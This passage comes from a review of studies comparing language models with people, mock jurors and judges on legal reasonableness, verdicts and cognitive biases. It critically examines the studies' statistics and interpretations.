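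The mean answers for the number of weeks before a criminal trial were 17.1 for the average, 6.9 for the ideal and 9.6 for the legally reasonable amount. For hours of notice from a landlord, they were 28, 35 and 31. The legally reasonable amount fell between the other two on 11 of the 13 quantities, while Tobia expected this on one in three by chance. In two experiments on 20 everyday quantities, such as hours of television a day, the same pattern held for 17 and 18 of the 20.

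Tobia picked legal quantities for which he expected the average and the ideal to differ, so the pattern may be less visible for other quantities. On ten of the 13 quantities, people's mean estimate of the legally reasonable amount was closer to the ideal than to the average.

Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *The Nature of Reasonableness*, put all 33 questions to 2,351 people in ten countries and compared the median answers. In nine countries, the reasonable amount lay between the average and the ideal, or equaled one of them, on at least 85% of the questions. In India, it did so on only 30%. The Indian answers were odd in other ways too. For example, the median answer for the ideal share of schoolchildren who are bullied was higher than the median answer for the average share, so the translation or the sample may be at fault. Counting ties also raises the figures a good deal.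 If only amounts strictly between the average and the ideal count, the figure drops to zero in India and 48.5% in Lithuania, though it stays above half in the other eight countries.

The amounts varied by country. For a landlord's notice, the German medians were 36 hours for the average amount, 48 for the reasonable amount and 55 for the ideal amount, while the American median was 24 hours for all three. Tobia and colleagues warn against concluding much from such differences, because they recruited people differently in each country. Even so, a model that answers 24 hours matches only the American sample.

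### Twenty-five quantities and 26 models

Patel and colleagues reused Tobia's 13 legal quantities and added 12 of their own, including the length of a traffic stop, the number of days the government can detain an immigrant to remove them, and the number of months an employer can bar a former employee from working for competitors. They asked about half of the 500 human respondents for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal amount. They asked the models only for the reasonable amount and, as with the first human group, told them to imagine making the judgment in a legal setting for a legal purpose.

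The 26 models came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Patel and colleagues asked each model every question 20 times, which gave 520 answers per question. They used a fresh session each time and told the models to give only a number, without any reasoning.

The questions contain almost no facts. Patel and colleagues chose this format because it matches earlier surveys and resembles what laypeople type into a chatbot. But a respondent cannot tell whether the landlord wants to fix a burst pipe or repaint a hallway, and the answer under a reasonableness standard is supposed to depend on such facts.

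Before comparing the answers, Patel and colleagues removed extreme ones. For both people and models, they usually found the range that held the middle half of the answers and dropped any answer that fell more than 1.5 times that range's width above or below it.

### Three tests, worked through immigrant detention

On immigrant detention, 219 human answers remained, with a median of 10 days, and 515 model answers, with a median of 90.

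The Brown–Forsythe test compares spread. It replaces each answer y with its distance from the median of its own group, z = |y − median|, and checks whether the average distance differs between people (H) and models (M). With n answers in a group, N in total and a bar for an average, the statistic is

W = (N − 2) × [n_H(z̄_H − z̄)² + n_M(z̄_M − z̄)²] ÷ Σ(z − z̄ of its own group)²

W is large when the two average distances are far apart compared with the variation inside each group. Running 25 tests makes a chance result more likely, so Patel and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test. Here W has to exceed roughly 9.6, and for detention it is 117.4. Because W squares the differences, it doesn't show which group varies more. The models vary more on the detention question, with a median distance from their own median of 60 days, compared with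 8 days for people.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions. Let F(x) be the share of a group's answers that are x days or fewer. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any x:

D = max |F_H(x) − F_M(x)|

For detention D is 0.78. That would happen if, say, 85% of people but only 7% of model answers were below 30 days.

The Brunner–Munzel test compares direction. It uses the chance that a model's answer exceeds a person's, as in the spilled-milk example:

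p = P(M > H) + ½P(M = H)

Pairing each of the 219 human answers with each of the 515 model answers gives 112,785 pairs. Since p is 0.94, the model's answer is higher in about 94% of them.

Removing extreme answers could have inflated this last figure. Another question kept 247 human answers, so at least 28 are missing from this one, and some of those may have been 90 days or more. Patel and colleagues call the trimming conservative because it narrows the human spread, which makes people look more like the models. But trimming can also affect whether people's answers tend to be higher or lower than the models', which their argument doesn't address. Even if all 28 missing answers had been higher than every model answer, p would still be 0.83.

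### Whether the models "generally track" people

Across the 25 questions, people and models differed significantly in spread on 20, in overall distribution on 23 and in direction on 19. Sixteen questions showed all three differences. The two that showed none were about the reasonable delay to a building project and the number of inappropriate comments a coworker can make before someone should report them. The table gives the medians that Patel and colleagues report in their text.

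| Quantity | People's median | Models' median | Chance that a model's answer is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days | 0.94 |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 0.79 |
| Ban on working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months | 0.78 |
| Traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.66 |
| GPS tracking of a suspect without a warrant | 1 week | 2 weeks | 0.62 |
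| Likelihood that a polluter will pollute again | 50% | 30% | 0.29 |
| Carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% | 0.17 |

(The article's text gives the GPS medians in days, but the question asked for weeks.)

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models generally track human judgments and that no median is "wildly divergent." The detention medians are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. A 60-day detention is six times the median human limit but well below the median model limit, so a lawyer who used the models to predict how the public would see it would be wrong.

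The argument for the broader conclusion is that the detention result is unusual. D reaches 0.5 on only four questions, and only four have model answers that are higher than the human ones in at least 80% of pairs or in at most 20%. With hundreds of answers on each side, a test can also detect differences too small to matter. For example, model and human answers about the share of medical details a patient wants to hear differ significantly in spread and distribution, but neither group tends to give higher numbers.

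The article doesn't define how close the models' answers must be to people's to count as a match. Its favorable verdict rests partly on looking at plots and partly on the observation that model answers usually fall within the range of human ones, which is easy to achieve because that range is so wide. A stricter test would set a margin beforehand, for example that the models' median must be within 25% of people's. Of the seven pairs in the table, only the traffic stop would pass, and only just. Those seven are not a fair sample, since Patel and colleagues report them to illustrate differences, but applying the same test to all 25 would be more informative than counting significant results.

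### Spread: often narrower, sometimes wider

Patel and colleagues emphasize that the models' answers vary less than people's, and believe that the models sometimes treat a standard as a rule. The models almost always gave 24 hours for a landlord's notice, and at least half of their answers for the price of a permit to demonstrate in a park were $50.

On the notice question, the typical respondent agreed with the models, but the models' homogeneous answers barely reflect the large minority who wanted longer notice. D is 0.44, and the chance that a model's answer is higher than a person's is 0.32. If every model answer were exactly 24 hours, these figures would imply that about 8% of people answered less than 24 hours, 48% answered 24 and 44% answered more.

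The pattern of more homogeneous model answers is less general than the count of 20 significant differences suggests. Patel and colleagues report the median distance from the median for 22 of the questions. The models' figure is smaller than people's on 13, equal on four and larger on five: detention, GPS tracking, attorney's fees, the time to reflect on a risky business proposal, and the gap between a used car's odometer reading and its true mileage. For the odometer, the figure is 2,000 miles for models and 100 for people. Four of these five are among the 20 significant differences, so that count includes questions on which the models' answers vary more than people's.

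Exclusions may also have made the models look more uniform. Patel and colleagues dropped extreme answers and those without a usable number, which left only 392 of the 520 model answers on the number of days to accept a contract. The median distance on this question was 2 days for the models and 3 for people, a small gap that the excluded quarter might account for.

### What 520 answers are worth

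The 520 answers came from 26 models made by six companies, including five versions of Gemini and six of Claude, but the significance tests treat the answers as independent observations. If one model gives unusual answers about attorney's fees, other models from the same company may well do the same.

Twenty calls to one model are also not equivalent to 20 respondents. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, one of the 26 models, for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of calls. They also gave it combinations of personas and survey questions, repeating each 50 times, and all 50 answers were identical in 57% of the combinations. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports similar failures in Gemini 3.0 Pro, so using a newer or larger model does not remove the problem.

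Under a standard formula for clustered samples, the 520 answers carry about as much information as 520 ÷ (1 + 19ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between models. If half the variation lies between models, that is about 50. If each model gives the same answer every time, the number is 26, and similarity among models from the same company lowers it further.

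The correction would raise the p-values without changing the estimates. A gap as wide as the one on detention would probably still be significant. Smaller gaps might not be, such as the one on the time to return a product, where the model's answer is higher with a probability of 0.41. A simple remedy would be to take one median per model and count how many of the 26 medians are above people's median.

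It is also unclear which population the tests apply to. In a survey of people, a significant result means that another sample from the same population would probably show the difference too. Patel and colleagues did not draw their models at random from any population, so the p-values mostly indicate that further calls to the same 26 models would give similar answers. That is weak evidence about how next year's model would answer.

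Models may capture the spread of human answers better when asked to predict it directly. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict, in a single answer, what share of the public would choose each option on 100 opinion questions. They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares, so 0 is a perfect match. The error was 0.22, compared with 0.46 when they pooled answers from 100 personas. A model that always answers 24 hours might therefore still be able to predict that many people want more notice. Patel and colleagues did not ask for such predictions, so their results show how uniformly models answer, but not how well they could predict human disagreement.

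### Judgment or a remembered rule

Patel and colleagues argue that the answers to their questions, unlike the minimum age for a US senator, are unlikely to exist in the training data. But for at least two of the quantities, the models' typical answer is a figure in a statute. California's Civil Code requires a landlord to give reasonable notice and presumes that 24 hours is reasonable unless the evidence shows otherwise. Federal immigration law gives the government 90 days to remove a person after a final removal order and requires detention during that period. In *Zadvydas v. Davis* (2001), the US Supreme Court treated six months of detention after such an order as presumptively reasonable.

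The wording encourages this kind of recall, because the prompt asks for a legally reasonable quantity and several of the new questions ask what the government or an employer "can" do. Someone who knows the law may well give the legal limit, while someone who doesn't will probably say what seems fair. If so, part of the gap between 10 and 90 days reflects legal knowledge rather than a different view of how long is reasonable.

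Recall of legal rules explains the answers on notice better than those on detention. Almost all models answered 24 hours on notice, as expected if they were repeating a rule. On detention, half of the answers were at least 60 days away from 90, so many models were not repeating the statute. Recall also does not fully explain the answers on trial delay. The federal Speedy Trial Act generally allows 70 days, or 10 weeks, before a trial must start, but the models' median answer was 12 weeks.

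People may be recalling rules too. American respondents in the cross-cultural study gave 24 hours as the average, the reasonable and the ideal notice, perhaps because leases and statutes have made it the customary figure. If so, the models and the public agree because both have learned the same convention. Knowing the convention would be enough to predict survey answers, but the agreement would not show that the models can work out a reasonable period where no convention exists.

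Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the facts, for example by asking about a tenant who sleeps during the day or a leak that is damaging the flat below. A model that still answered 24 hours in both cases would be applying a rule. Researchers could also focus on quantities that no statute specifies, and compare the models with lawyers as well as laypeople.

The possibility that the models copied answers from Tobia's study is a smaller worry. He published the mean answers to 13 of the questions years before the models were released, but the models did not reproduce his means for a landlord's notice, which ranged from 28 to 35 hours.

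### Government and companies

Patel and colleagues report that the models' answers favor the government more than people's do. As the table shows, the models gave longer times than people did for traffic stops, detentions, waits for trial and GPS tracking. Patel and colleagues also find a weaker tendency to favor companies. The models gave lower amounts for safety spending, longer bans on working for competitors and a lower estimate of the chance that a polluter will offend again.

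Answers to other questions in the same survey tilt the other way. The models would set a lower limit than people would on what a city may charge for a permit to demonstrate, and they would tolerate smaller cost overruns from a builder and fewer data breaches from a technology company. But some questions that Patel and colleagues do not count would strengthen the first tilt, since the models accept higher interest rates and larger errors on a used car's odometer than people do. The size of the tilt therefore depends on which questions are counted, and Patel and colleagues chose those after seeing the answers. They acknowledge that they did not design the questions to detect such a bias.

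The pollution question is also ambiguous. The paper interprets the models' 30% as a more trusting forecast than people's 50%. But a respondent asked for a "reasonable" likelihood of reoffending might give the highest likelihood that society should accept, in which case 30% is the stricter answer.

Patel and colleagues note that their sample of human respondents may lean liberal, though they did not ask about politics. Views on immigrant detention and police stops divide along political lines in the United States, so a more conservative sample might have given answers closer to the models'.

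### Whose answers the models resemble

To find out which people the models resemble most, Patel and colleagues rescaled the answers to each question to run from 0 to 1 and treated a full set of 25 answers as a list of coordinates. They then compared lists by cosine similarity, which for lists a and b is

cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

It equals 1 when two lists are proportional to each other. The models were slightly more similar to men than to women, to white than to non-white respondents, to people aged 45 or over than to younger people, and to people with a bachelor's degree than to those without one.

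The differences are small. The largest is for education, where the average similarity is 0.706 for people with a degree and 0.687 for those without. Cohen's d, which divides a difference between averages by the standard deviation, is 0.25 for education and 0.10 for gender. If one answer profile were drawn at random from each education group, the one from the group with a degree would be closer to the models about 57% of the time. In the same comparison by gender, the man's profile would be closer about 53% of the time.

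Patel and colleagues call all four differences statistically significant, but they tested simulated profiles, each assembled by drawing answers at random from a group's pool. The published figures imply about 10,000 draws per group. Ten times as many draws would make the test statistics about three times as large without surveying anyone else. Only about 65 of the people who gave reasonable amounts did not describe themselves as white. To test whether the differences would hold for other people, one would have to resample the respondents themselves and see how much the result changes.

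Patel and colleagues compared the groups one question at a time and found significant differences between people's answers on only three of the 25 questions. Respondents with a degree gave higher figures for attorney's fees, and men gave higher figures for interest rates and permit prices. Every family of models was closer to the more educated group on attorney's fees, and four of the six families were closer to men on interest rates. The models tended to give higher numbers than people in general on both questions, so they would be closer to whichever group gave the higher numbers, even if they had learned nothing about how men or graduates think.

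### Toward the ideal or the average

Patel and colleagues collected ideal amounts to see whether models that differ from people lean toward the ideal or away from it. They plotted these answers but reported no test. They also didn't ask for average amounts, so they cannot check whether the models, like Tobia's respondents, place the reasonable amount between the average and the ideal.

The 13 quantities that the two studies share give a rough indication of whether the models lean toward the ideal or the average. Tobia's means show whether the ideal is higher or lower than the legally reasonable amount, and the Brunner–Munzel results show whether the models' answers are higher or lower than people's. The models' answers differ significantly from people's on eight of the 13. On six of those, the models lean away from the ideal and toward the average, with less notice from landlords, less time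 to return a product, less spending on safety, longer waits for trial, higher attorney's fees and higher interest rates. They lean toward the ideal on building costs and repeat pollution.

Six or more out of eight would happen by chance about 14% of the time, and the two studies surveyed different people, so this is only weak evidence. But it suggests another possible reason why the models' answers appear to favor government and companies. The answers may reflect what usually happens, while people also consider what ought to happen.

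An older study, *Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite lean. It asked GPT-4 for the average amount, the ideal amount and the first number that came to mind for 36 everyday quantities. The first number fell on the ideal side of the average for 24 of them. However, 32 of the 36 first numbers were between 2 and 6. For calories eaten in a day, the first number was 3.7 and the average was 2,400. Since GPT-4 put the ideal below the average for 30 of the quantities, small numbers would tend to fall on the ideal side.

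Their experiment with an invented hobby, "glubbing," is more convincing. They gave GPT-4 the weekly hours that 100 people spent glubbing, with a grade for each person. In some versions more hours earned better grades, and in others fewer hours did. GPT-4 reported the average accurately, but the first number it gave shifted toward the hours with better grades. The same method could test legal quantities if people answered the same questions.

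### Newer models

The 26 models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares estimates of everyday norms by two later models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with survey averages from many societies. Within a society, Claude Opus 4.6's estimates had a correlation of about 0.88 with the survey averages, so it was good at telling which behavior people accept more. But its estimates varied about 26% more from one situation to another than the survey averages did, and both models understated the differences between societies. The study didn't test legal reasonableness, so we can't tell from it whether a newer model would still answer 90 days where people answer 10.

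## Mock-jury studies repeated with models as jurors

In Jaeger's stories, nobody disputes that the company declined the precaution or that the accident happened, so respondents only have to judge the company's conduct. Jurors also have to decide what happened. A mock-jury experiment therefore gives people a trial record, with testimony, lawyers' arguments and the judge's instructions, and asks for a verdict. The instructions include the burden of proof, which is how sure jurors must be. They must be sure beyond reasonable doubt to convict someone of a crime, but a plaintiff in a negligence case usually wins if their claim is more likely true than not. Some experiments also have the jurors deliberate before they vote.

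Psychologists often use mock trials to find out where jurors go wrong, for example by changing the defendant's race while keeping the evidence the same. Repeating such an experiment on a model can show whether it reaches the same verdicts as people and makes the same mistakes. Shared mistakes make the model more useful to a lawyer who wants to predict a jury, but they are also a reason against letting the model decide anything itself.

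### One trial in 24 versions

Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, repeated a mock-jury experiment that Fraser, Pica and Pozzulo published in 2023. The original jurors read an eight-page transcript of a sexual-assault trial. Its 24 versions varied the defendant's race (Black or White), his job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five) and the time between the alleged assault and the report (5, 20 or 35 years). Sun and colleagues ran each version 32 times on each of three models, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving the models personas. Each of the 2,304 responses included a probability of guilt from 0 to 100 and a verdict.

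The models convicted in 21% of responses, compared with 49% for people. Yet they rated guilt as more likely on average, at about 64% compared with 59%, so they must have required more certainty before convicting. If jurors convict whenever their probability of guilt passes a fixed cutoff, and the probabilities follow a bell curve, then people's cutoff was roughly 59% and the models' was roughly 74%. The models would have convicted in almost two-thirds of responses if they had used people's cutoff.

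Sun and colleagues suggest that the models' higher threshold may be closer to what "beyond reasonable doubt" requires. If so, the models predicted people's verdicts badly because they followed the judge's instruction better than people did. A defense lawyer who relied on them would overestimate the chance of acquittal.

The 21% also averages over a large difference between models. Sun and colleagues report that verdicts did not differ significantly by model, but their regression figures imply that Claude 3.5 Sonnet convicted in only about 4 of its 768 responses, and never when the defendant was Black. The two OpenAI models must have convicted in about 31% of their responses. The test Sun and colleagues used fails when a group contains no convictions.

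The table compares the direction of people's verdicts with the models' conviction rates. Those rates are estimates calculated from the published odds ratios and the overall rate of 21%.

| Fact varied | Effect on people's verdicts | Models' conviction rates |
|---|---|---|
| White or Black defendant | More convictions of White defendants | 25% or 17% |
| Five accusers or one | More convictions with five | 39% or 3% |
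| Dentist or landscaper | No robust effect | 23% or 19% |
| Report after 5, 20 or 35 years | No robust effect | 25%, 21% or 17% |

Race and the number of accusers shifted the models' judgments in the same direction as people's. Only the effect of race is clearly a mistake, since race is no evidence of what the defendant did. Courts often keep other allegations from jurors for fear of prejudice, but five independent accounts can be real evidence. A delay in reporting is ambiguous too, because it may affect how well a witness remembers. The models gave weight to the delay, while people largely ignored it. This makes the models worse at predicting how people judge a case, but doesn't necessarily make them worse jurors.

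Before giving a verdict, the models answered nine questions, including one about how worried they were about appearing racist. That question could draw attention to race, but it did not create the bias against White defendants. A pilot study without the nine questions had found the same bias, though it was weaker than in people.

Sun and colleagues also showed the models two versions side by side and asked which defendant was more likely guilty. The models had judged the dentist somewhat more harshly in separate sessions, but when o1 saw both versions together, it chose the landscaper every time. The direction of a bias can therefore depend on whether the model sees the comparison, which supports Arbel's practice of showing only one version per session.

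The models' answers varied much less than people's. Within a single version of the case, the probabilities people gave had a standard deviation of between 22 and 32 points. Across all 24 versions, the figure was 11.8 for o1, 9.6 for GPT-4o and 2.7 for Claude. Sun and colleagues think this consistency could make legal decisions more stable, but is useful only if the decisions are accurate and fair. It also hides the almost even split among people on this case, which is important to a lawyer preparing for trial.

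### What jurors infer from a confession

Judges sometimes have to guess what a reasonable juror would infer from evidence. Suppose George and William are on trial together for robbery, and George has confessed that he did it with William. Under a line of US Supreme Court cases, whether the jury may hear the confession depends partly on how directly it points to William with his name edited out.

Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, tested that guess on about 1,200 American adults. Each read one of four versions of the confession, which either named William, replaced his name with a blank, called him "the other person," or implicated him only by inference. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely they were to find William guilty because of the confession. They gave no verdict and read only a short scenario, so the study is closer to a vignette experiment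 than a full mock trial.

The title refers to a juror one model invented in an early attempt to have models create their own, the manager from the television comedy *The Office*. For the main test, Harrington and Stillwell instead gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 each participant's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education, and asked them to answer as that person. GPT-4.1's ratings differed from the participants' by 2.52 points on average, Gemini's by 2.93 and Claude's by 3.36. Claude's ratings were on average 2.34 points too low and Gemini's 0.81 too high, while GPT-4.1's overestimates and underestimates balanced out.

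Harrington and Stillwell compare these errors with 2.03, the average distance between a participant's rating and the human mean, and conclude that even GPT-4.1 is less precise than real jurors. The comparison isn't like for like. The ratings of two participants chosen at random would differ by more than 2.03 on average because both vary, and by about 2.9 if ratings follow a bell curve. A model that reproduced the whole range of human answers could therefore score worse than GPT-4.1, while a model that gave the human mean for every participant would score 2.03 despite showing no disagreement.

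When the confession contained a blank or "the other person," people's average ratings ranged from 5.8 to 6.8, depending on their level of education, while Claude's ranged from 1.7 to 2.0. People apparently worked out that the man on trial beside George was probably his accomplice, whereas Claude stressed in its explanations that the statement did not name William. In the other two versions combined, Claude's averages were close to people's. A judge who consulted Claude would conclude that editing out the name protects William, but the human ratings suggest that it hardly does.

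Harrington and Stillwell also argue that the jurors' identities determined the models' answers. When the confession named William, GPT-4.1 answered 9 for all 46 of its Black jurors, all 33 with only a high school diploma and all 64 with incomes between $50,000 and $75,000. But a simpler explanation for these identical answers is that GPT-4.1 answered 9 for almost every juror and made little use of the profiles. It is unclear whether Gemini exaggerated political differences, because the article gives two conflicting sets of averages for its Republican and Democratic jurors.

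Finally, they trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, on the mean or most common human answer to each question, and its ratings moved much closer to people's. This training would teach the model the typical answer but not how widely people's answers differ. They also did not set aside any answers for testing, so the improvement may not extend to other evidence.

### The order of the evidence

A verdict should not depend on whether jurors hear the incriminating evidence first or last. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested for this order effect using six simplified Polish criminal cases that Wojciechowski and colleagues had earlier given to judges, prosecutors, defense attorneys and laypeople. Each case had an incriminating part and an exonerating part. About half the time, respondents rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 only after both parts, and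 the rest of the time they also rated it after the first part. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each produced 720 final ratings under instructions similar to those the people had received.

The table shows how many points higher the average final rating was when the incriminating evidence came last.

| | Rating only at the end | Rating midway and at the end |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
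| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

GPT-4o made the same mistake as people, and made it somewhat more strongly when it gave only one rating. GPT-5.2 was much less sensitive to order, so it judges these cases better than GPT-4o but is less useful for predicting how people would judge them. A lawyer who used GPT-5.2 to decide when to call a damaging witness would underestimate how much the timing matters.

A similar average effect can also hide a different pattern. Giving a rating midway through made people put more weight on whatever they read next, so their final ratings rose in one order and fell in the other. In GPT-4o, the midway rating raised the final rating in both orders. Bessis and colleagues tried to reduce the models' biases by changing the instructions. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced the effect of order by 0.32 points but did not remove it.

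### Hindsight and negligence

Hindsight is a more direct problem for the reasonable person standard. Jurors should judge the defendant's care by the information available at the time, but they always know that harm followed. If that knowledge makes the harm seem more foreseeable than it was, they will find carelessness too often.

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (2023), Almeida, Nunes and colleagues repeated two hindsight experiments by Kneer and Skoczeń, with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 as respondents. In one, respondents estimated how likely a bad outcome was and then learned whether it had happened. They then rated the person's negligence, blame and deserved punishment, among other things. People rated the same conduct as more negligent when it had ended badly, and so did every model except Gemini Pro, which gave only 28 usable responses out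 of 100.

The effects were far larger in the models than in people. The largest effect on any of the people's ratings was a Cohen's d of 0.83, while the effect on Claude 2.1's negligence ratings was 5.77. Part of this gap arises because the models' answers varied about half as much as people's. With that narrower spread, people's shift in points would give a d of about 1.5, so this difference doesn't explain most of Claude's effect.

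In the second experiment, respondents saw both outcomes together, which let them notice that the conduct was identical. The effect of the outcome on people's negligence ratings shrank to 0.26. GPT-4's ratings no longer differed significantly between outcomes, Claude 2.1's still differed a great deal (1.73), and Llama 2's differed even more than before. Asking a model to judge the conduct under both outcomes might therefore correct hindsight bias in some models and worsen it in others. It would also be a poor way to predict a jury's decision, because real jurors hear only about the outcome that occurred.

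These models date from 2023, and nobody seems to have published a similar test of negligence ratings on newer ones. GPT-5.2 responded less to the order of evidence, which is a reason not to assume that current models still exaggerate hindsight, but not evidence that they have stopped.

### Newer models and simulated deliberation

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) is the largest study of simulated jurors, and it had no human participants. Wu collected 432,000 decisions from 20 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 500 invented criminal cases. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, the defendants' statements to the court and the juror profiles. Wu scored each verdict by the severity of the crime, from 0 for not guilty to 15, and compared verdicts with and without the statement.

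For most models, the statement left the verdict unchanged in 70% to 80% of cases. It made 15 of the 20 models harsher on average, but by less than 0.6 points. Wu compares the unchanged verdicts with research suggesting that most human jurors make up their minds early. However, a statement may leave a verdict unchanged because it adds little, and finding out whether it would have changed people's verdicts would require testing people on the same cases. The models were also generally more lenient toward defendants whose background matched the juror's, which resembles some findings about people, but they may just have been following cues that GPT-5.4 wrote into the profiles.

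Wu's jurors decide alone, whereas *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) simulates deliberation. The simulation is based on *12 Angry Men*, a film in which one dissenter gradually wins over the other eleven jurors. The most common outcome was a hung jury. The simulated dissenter argued recognizably like the character in the film, but the others rarely changed their votes. Llama-4-Scout was the only model whose jurors reached a verdict, although it was not the strongest on standard benchmarks. The paper calls it the most human-like, but the comparison is with a screenplay, and real juries may not behave like the film either. Still, the result suggests that polling twelve separate model sessions and having them deliberate are different tests, and that a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

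### From guilt to reasonable care

No published experiment seems to have given models the full record of a negligence trial and compared their verdicts with those of mock jurors. The closest is Arbel's repetition of Jaeger's experiment, in which models gave negligence verdicts but there were no witnesses or disputed facts. None of the studies in this section had models award damages.

Some of the criminal findings, such as the effect of evidence order and the models' homogeneity, probably carry over to civil cases because they aren't specific to crime. The models' reluctance to find against a defendant may not, because the civil burden of proof is lower. In the sexual-assault study, the models mostly put the probability of guilt above 50% but below the level at which they convicted. They were more lenient than people under the criminal burden, but if they had applied the civil burden to the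 same probabilities, and these followed a bell curve, they would have found against the defendant in about 87% of responses, compared with about 63% for people.

The question for the jury is also different. Sun's simulated jurors had to decide whether an assault took place, and nobody doubted that it would have been wrong. In *Ortega*, the jurors had to infer how long the milk had been on the floor and then decide whether that was too long. A model could estimate that time as people do and still set a different standard of care, and a criminal trial like Sun's would not reveal that difference.

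## Comparisons with judges and decided cases

Researchers compare models with judges by giving a model either a case that judges decided in an experiment or a real court decision with the outcome removed, and asking it to decide the case. In an experiment, researchers can change one fact at a time. Real decisions are far more numerous, but they may be in the model's training data, and each exists in only one version.

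### An appeal with two defendants

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had given to 31 US federal judges in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. The judges had to decide whether to affirm the trial court's decision. The experiment varied whether the precedent, an earlier ruling on the same legal point, supported the trial court, and whether the case papers portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically. The defendant's character had no bearing on the legal question.

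The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they affirmed the decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would influence the judges more than the defendant would. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention what the defendant was like. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the same case to 91 students from elite US law schools, who instead followed the law and largely ignored the defendant's character.

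GPT-4o behaved like the students. Tech.co, a technology news site, reports that the model followed the precedent in more than 90% of its decisions, and the students did so in about 85%.

The judges' results are less precise than the contrast suggests. Each defendant came before only about 15 judges, so a 95% confidence interval for the 45-point gap runs from roughly 15 to 75 points. With so few judges, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of precedent as large as 30 points. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that sympathy swayed the judges, but weak evidence that precedent had no effect.

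Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and they edited, reports that they asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, in another attempt, told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Its failure to predict the panel's ruling is the more serious problem for a lawyer preparing an appeal, who needs to know what the panel will do.

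The summary attributes this behavior to the model's architecture, but a few failed prompts cannot establish that. Posner gave a different explanation in an April 2026 lecture, covered in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He argued that models learn law from judicial opinions, which contain the "official story" of a decision but not the motives behind it. The judges Spamann and Klöhn studied fit that explanation well, since anyone who read only their reasons would think the precedent had decided the appeal.

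However, irrelevant details can affect GPT-4o's judgments in other tasks. In the Polish criminal cases that Bessis and colleagues used, it rated defendants as more guilty when the incriminating evidence came last. There it had to judge how convincing the evidence was, whereas in the appeal it had to answer a legal question and had a precedent to follow. Deciding whether a shop took reasonable care is in some ways more like judging evidence, so GPT-4o may be less formalist there than it was in the appeal.

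### A rule and a standard in a road accident

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), compares a rule with a standard. It repeats an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024), in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a claim from an invented car accident. The accident happened in one of those states, and both parties lived in the other.

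Some of the judges had to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, which has a rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. The others imagined sitting in South Dakota, which uses a standard that applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The researchers read that standard as pointing to the state where both parties lived.

Judges followed the law about 77% of the time under the rule and less than half the time under the standard, but Klerman and Spamann call this at best weak evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do. They found no sign that judges favored the more sympathetic party, even though they tested about twice as many judges as the war crimes experiment. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on a legal blog, they add that judges leaned somewhat toward plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard.

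GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time, under both the rule and the standard. The correct state changed with the court, so the models did distinguish the rule from the standard. Unlike the models, the judges were less uniform under the standard than under the rule.

Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, but they concede that a judge who departs from it under a standard may be using the discretion the standard gives. According to the summary on Lutzi's blog, however, the judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to apply the old rule about the place of the accident, which looks more like habit than a careful weighing of the circumstances.

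The models' perfect score is also hard to interpret. Either the standard has a clear answer whenever both parties live in the same state, which makes consistency easy, or it leaves the matter open, and the models gave a uniform answer to a question on which judges may reasonably differ. Researchers could find out which is true by adding facts that favor a different answer, such as a passenger from a third state, and checking whether the models' answers begin to vary.

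### Whether the judges were wrong

One reading of the war crimes experiment is that the judges erred and GPT-4o did what judges are supposed to do. The defendant's character influenced the judges even though it was legally irrelevant. They left it out of their reasons, which suggests they either did not notice its influence or did not want to defend it.

Posner and Saran lean toward the opposite view. They assume that experienced judges generally judge better than students, and infer that a model resembling the students lacks something experience teaches, including a sense of when following precedent would be unjust. Posner asked his lecture audience whether they would want law students to be judges. Some judges have openly defended the role of emotion in judging. Reason quotes Justice William Brennan, who considered sensitivity to one's "intuitive and passionate responses" a desirable part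 of the work.

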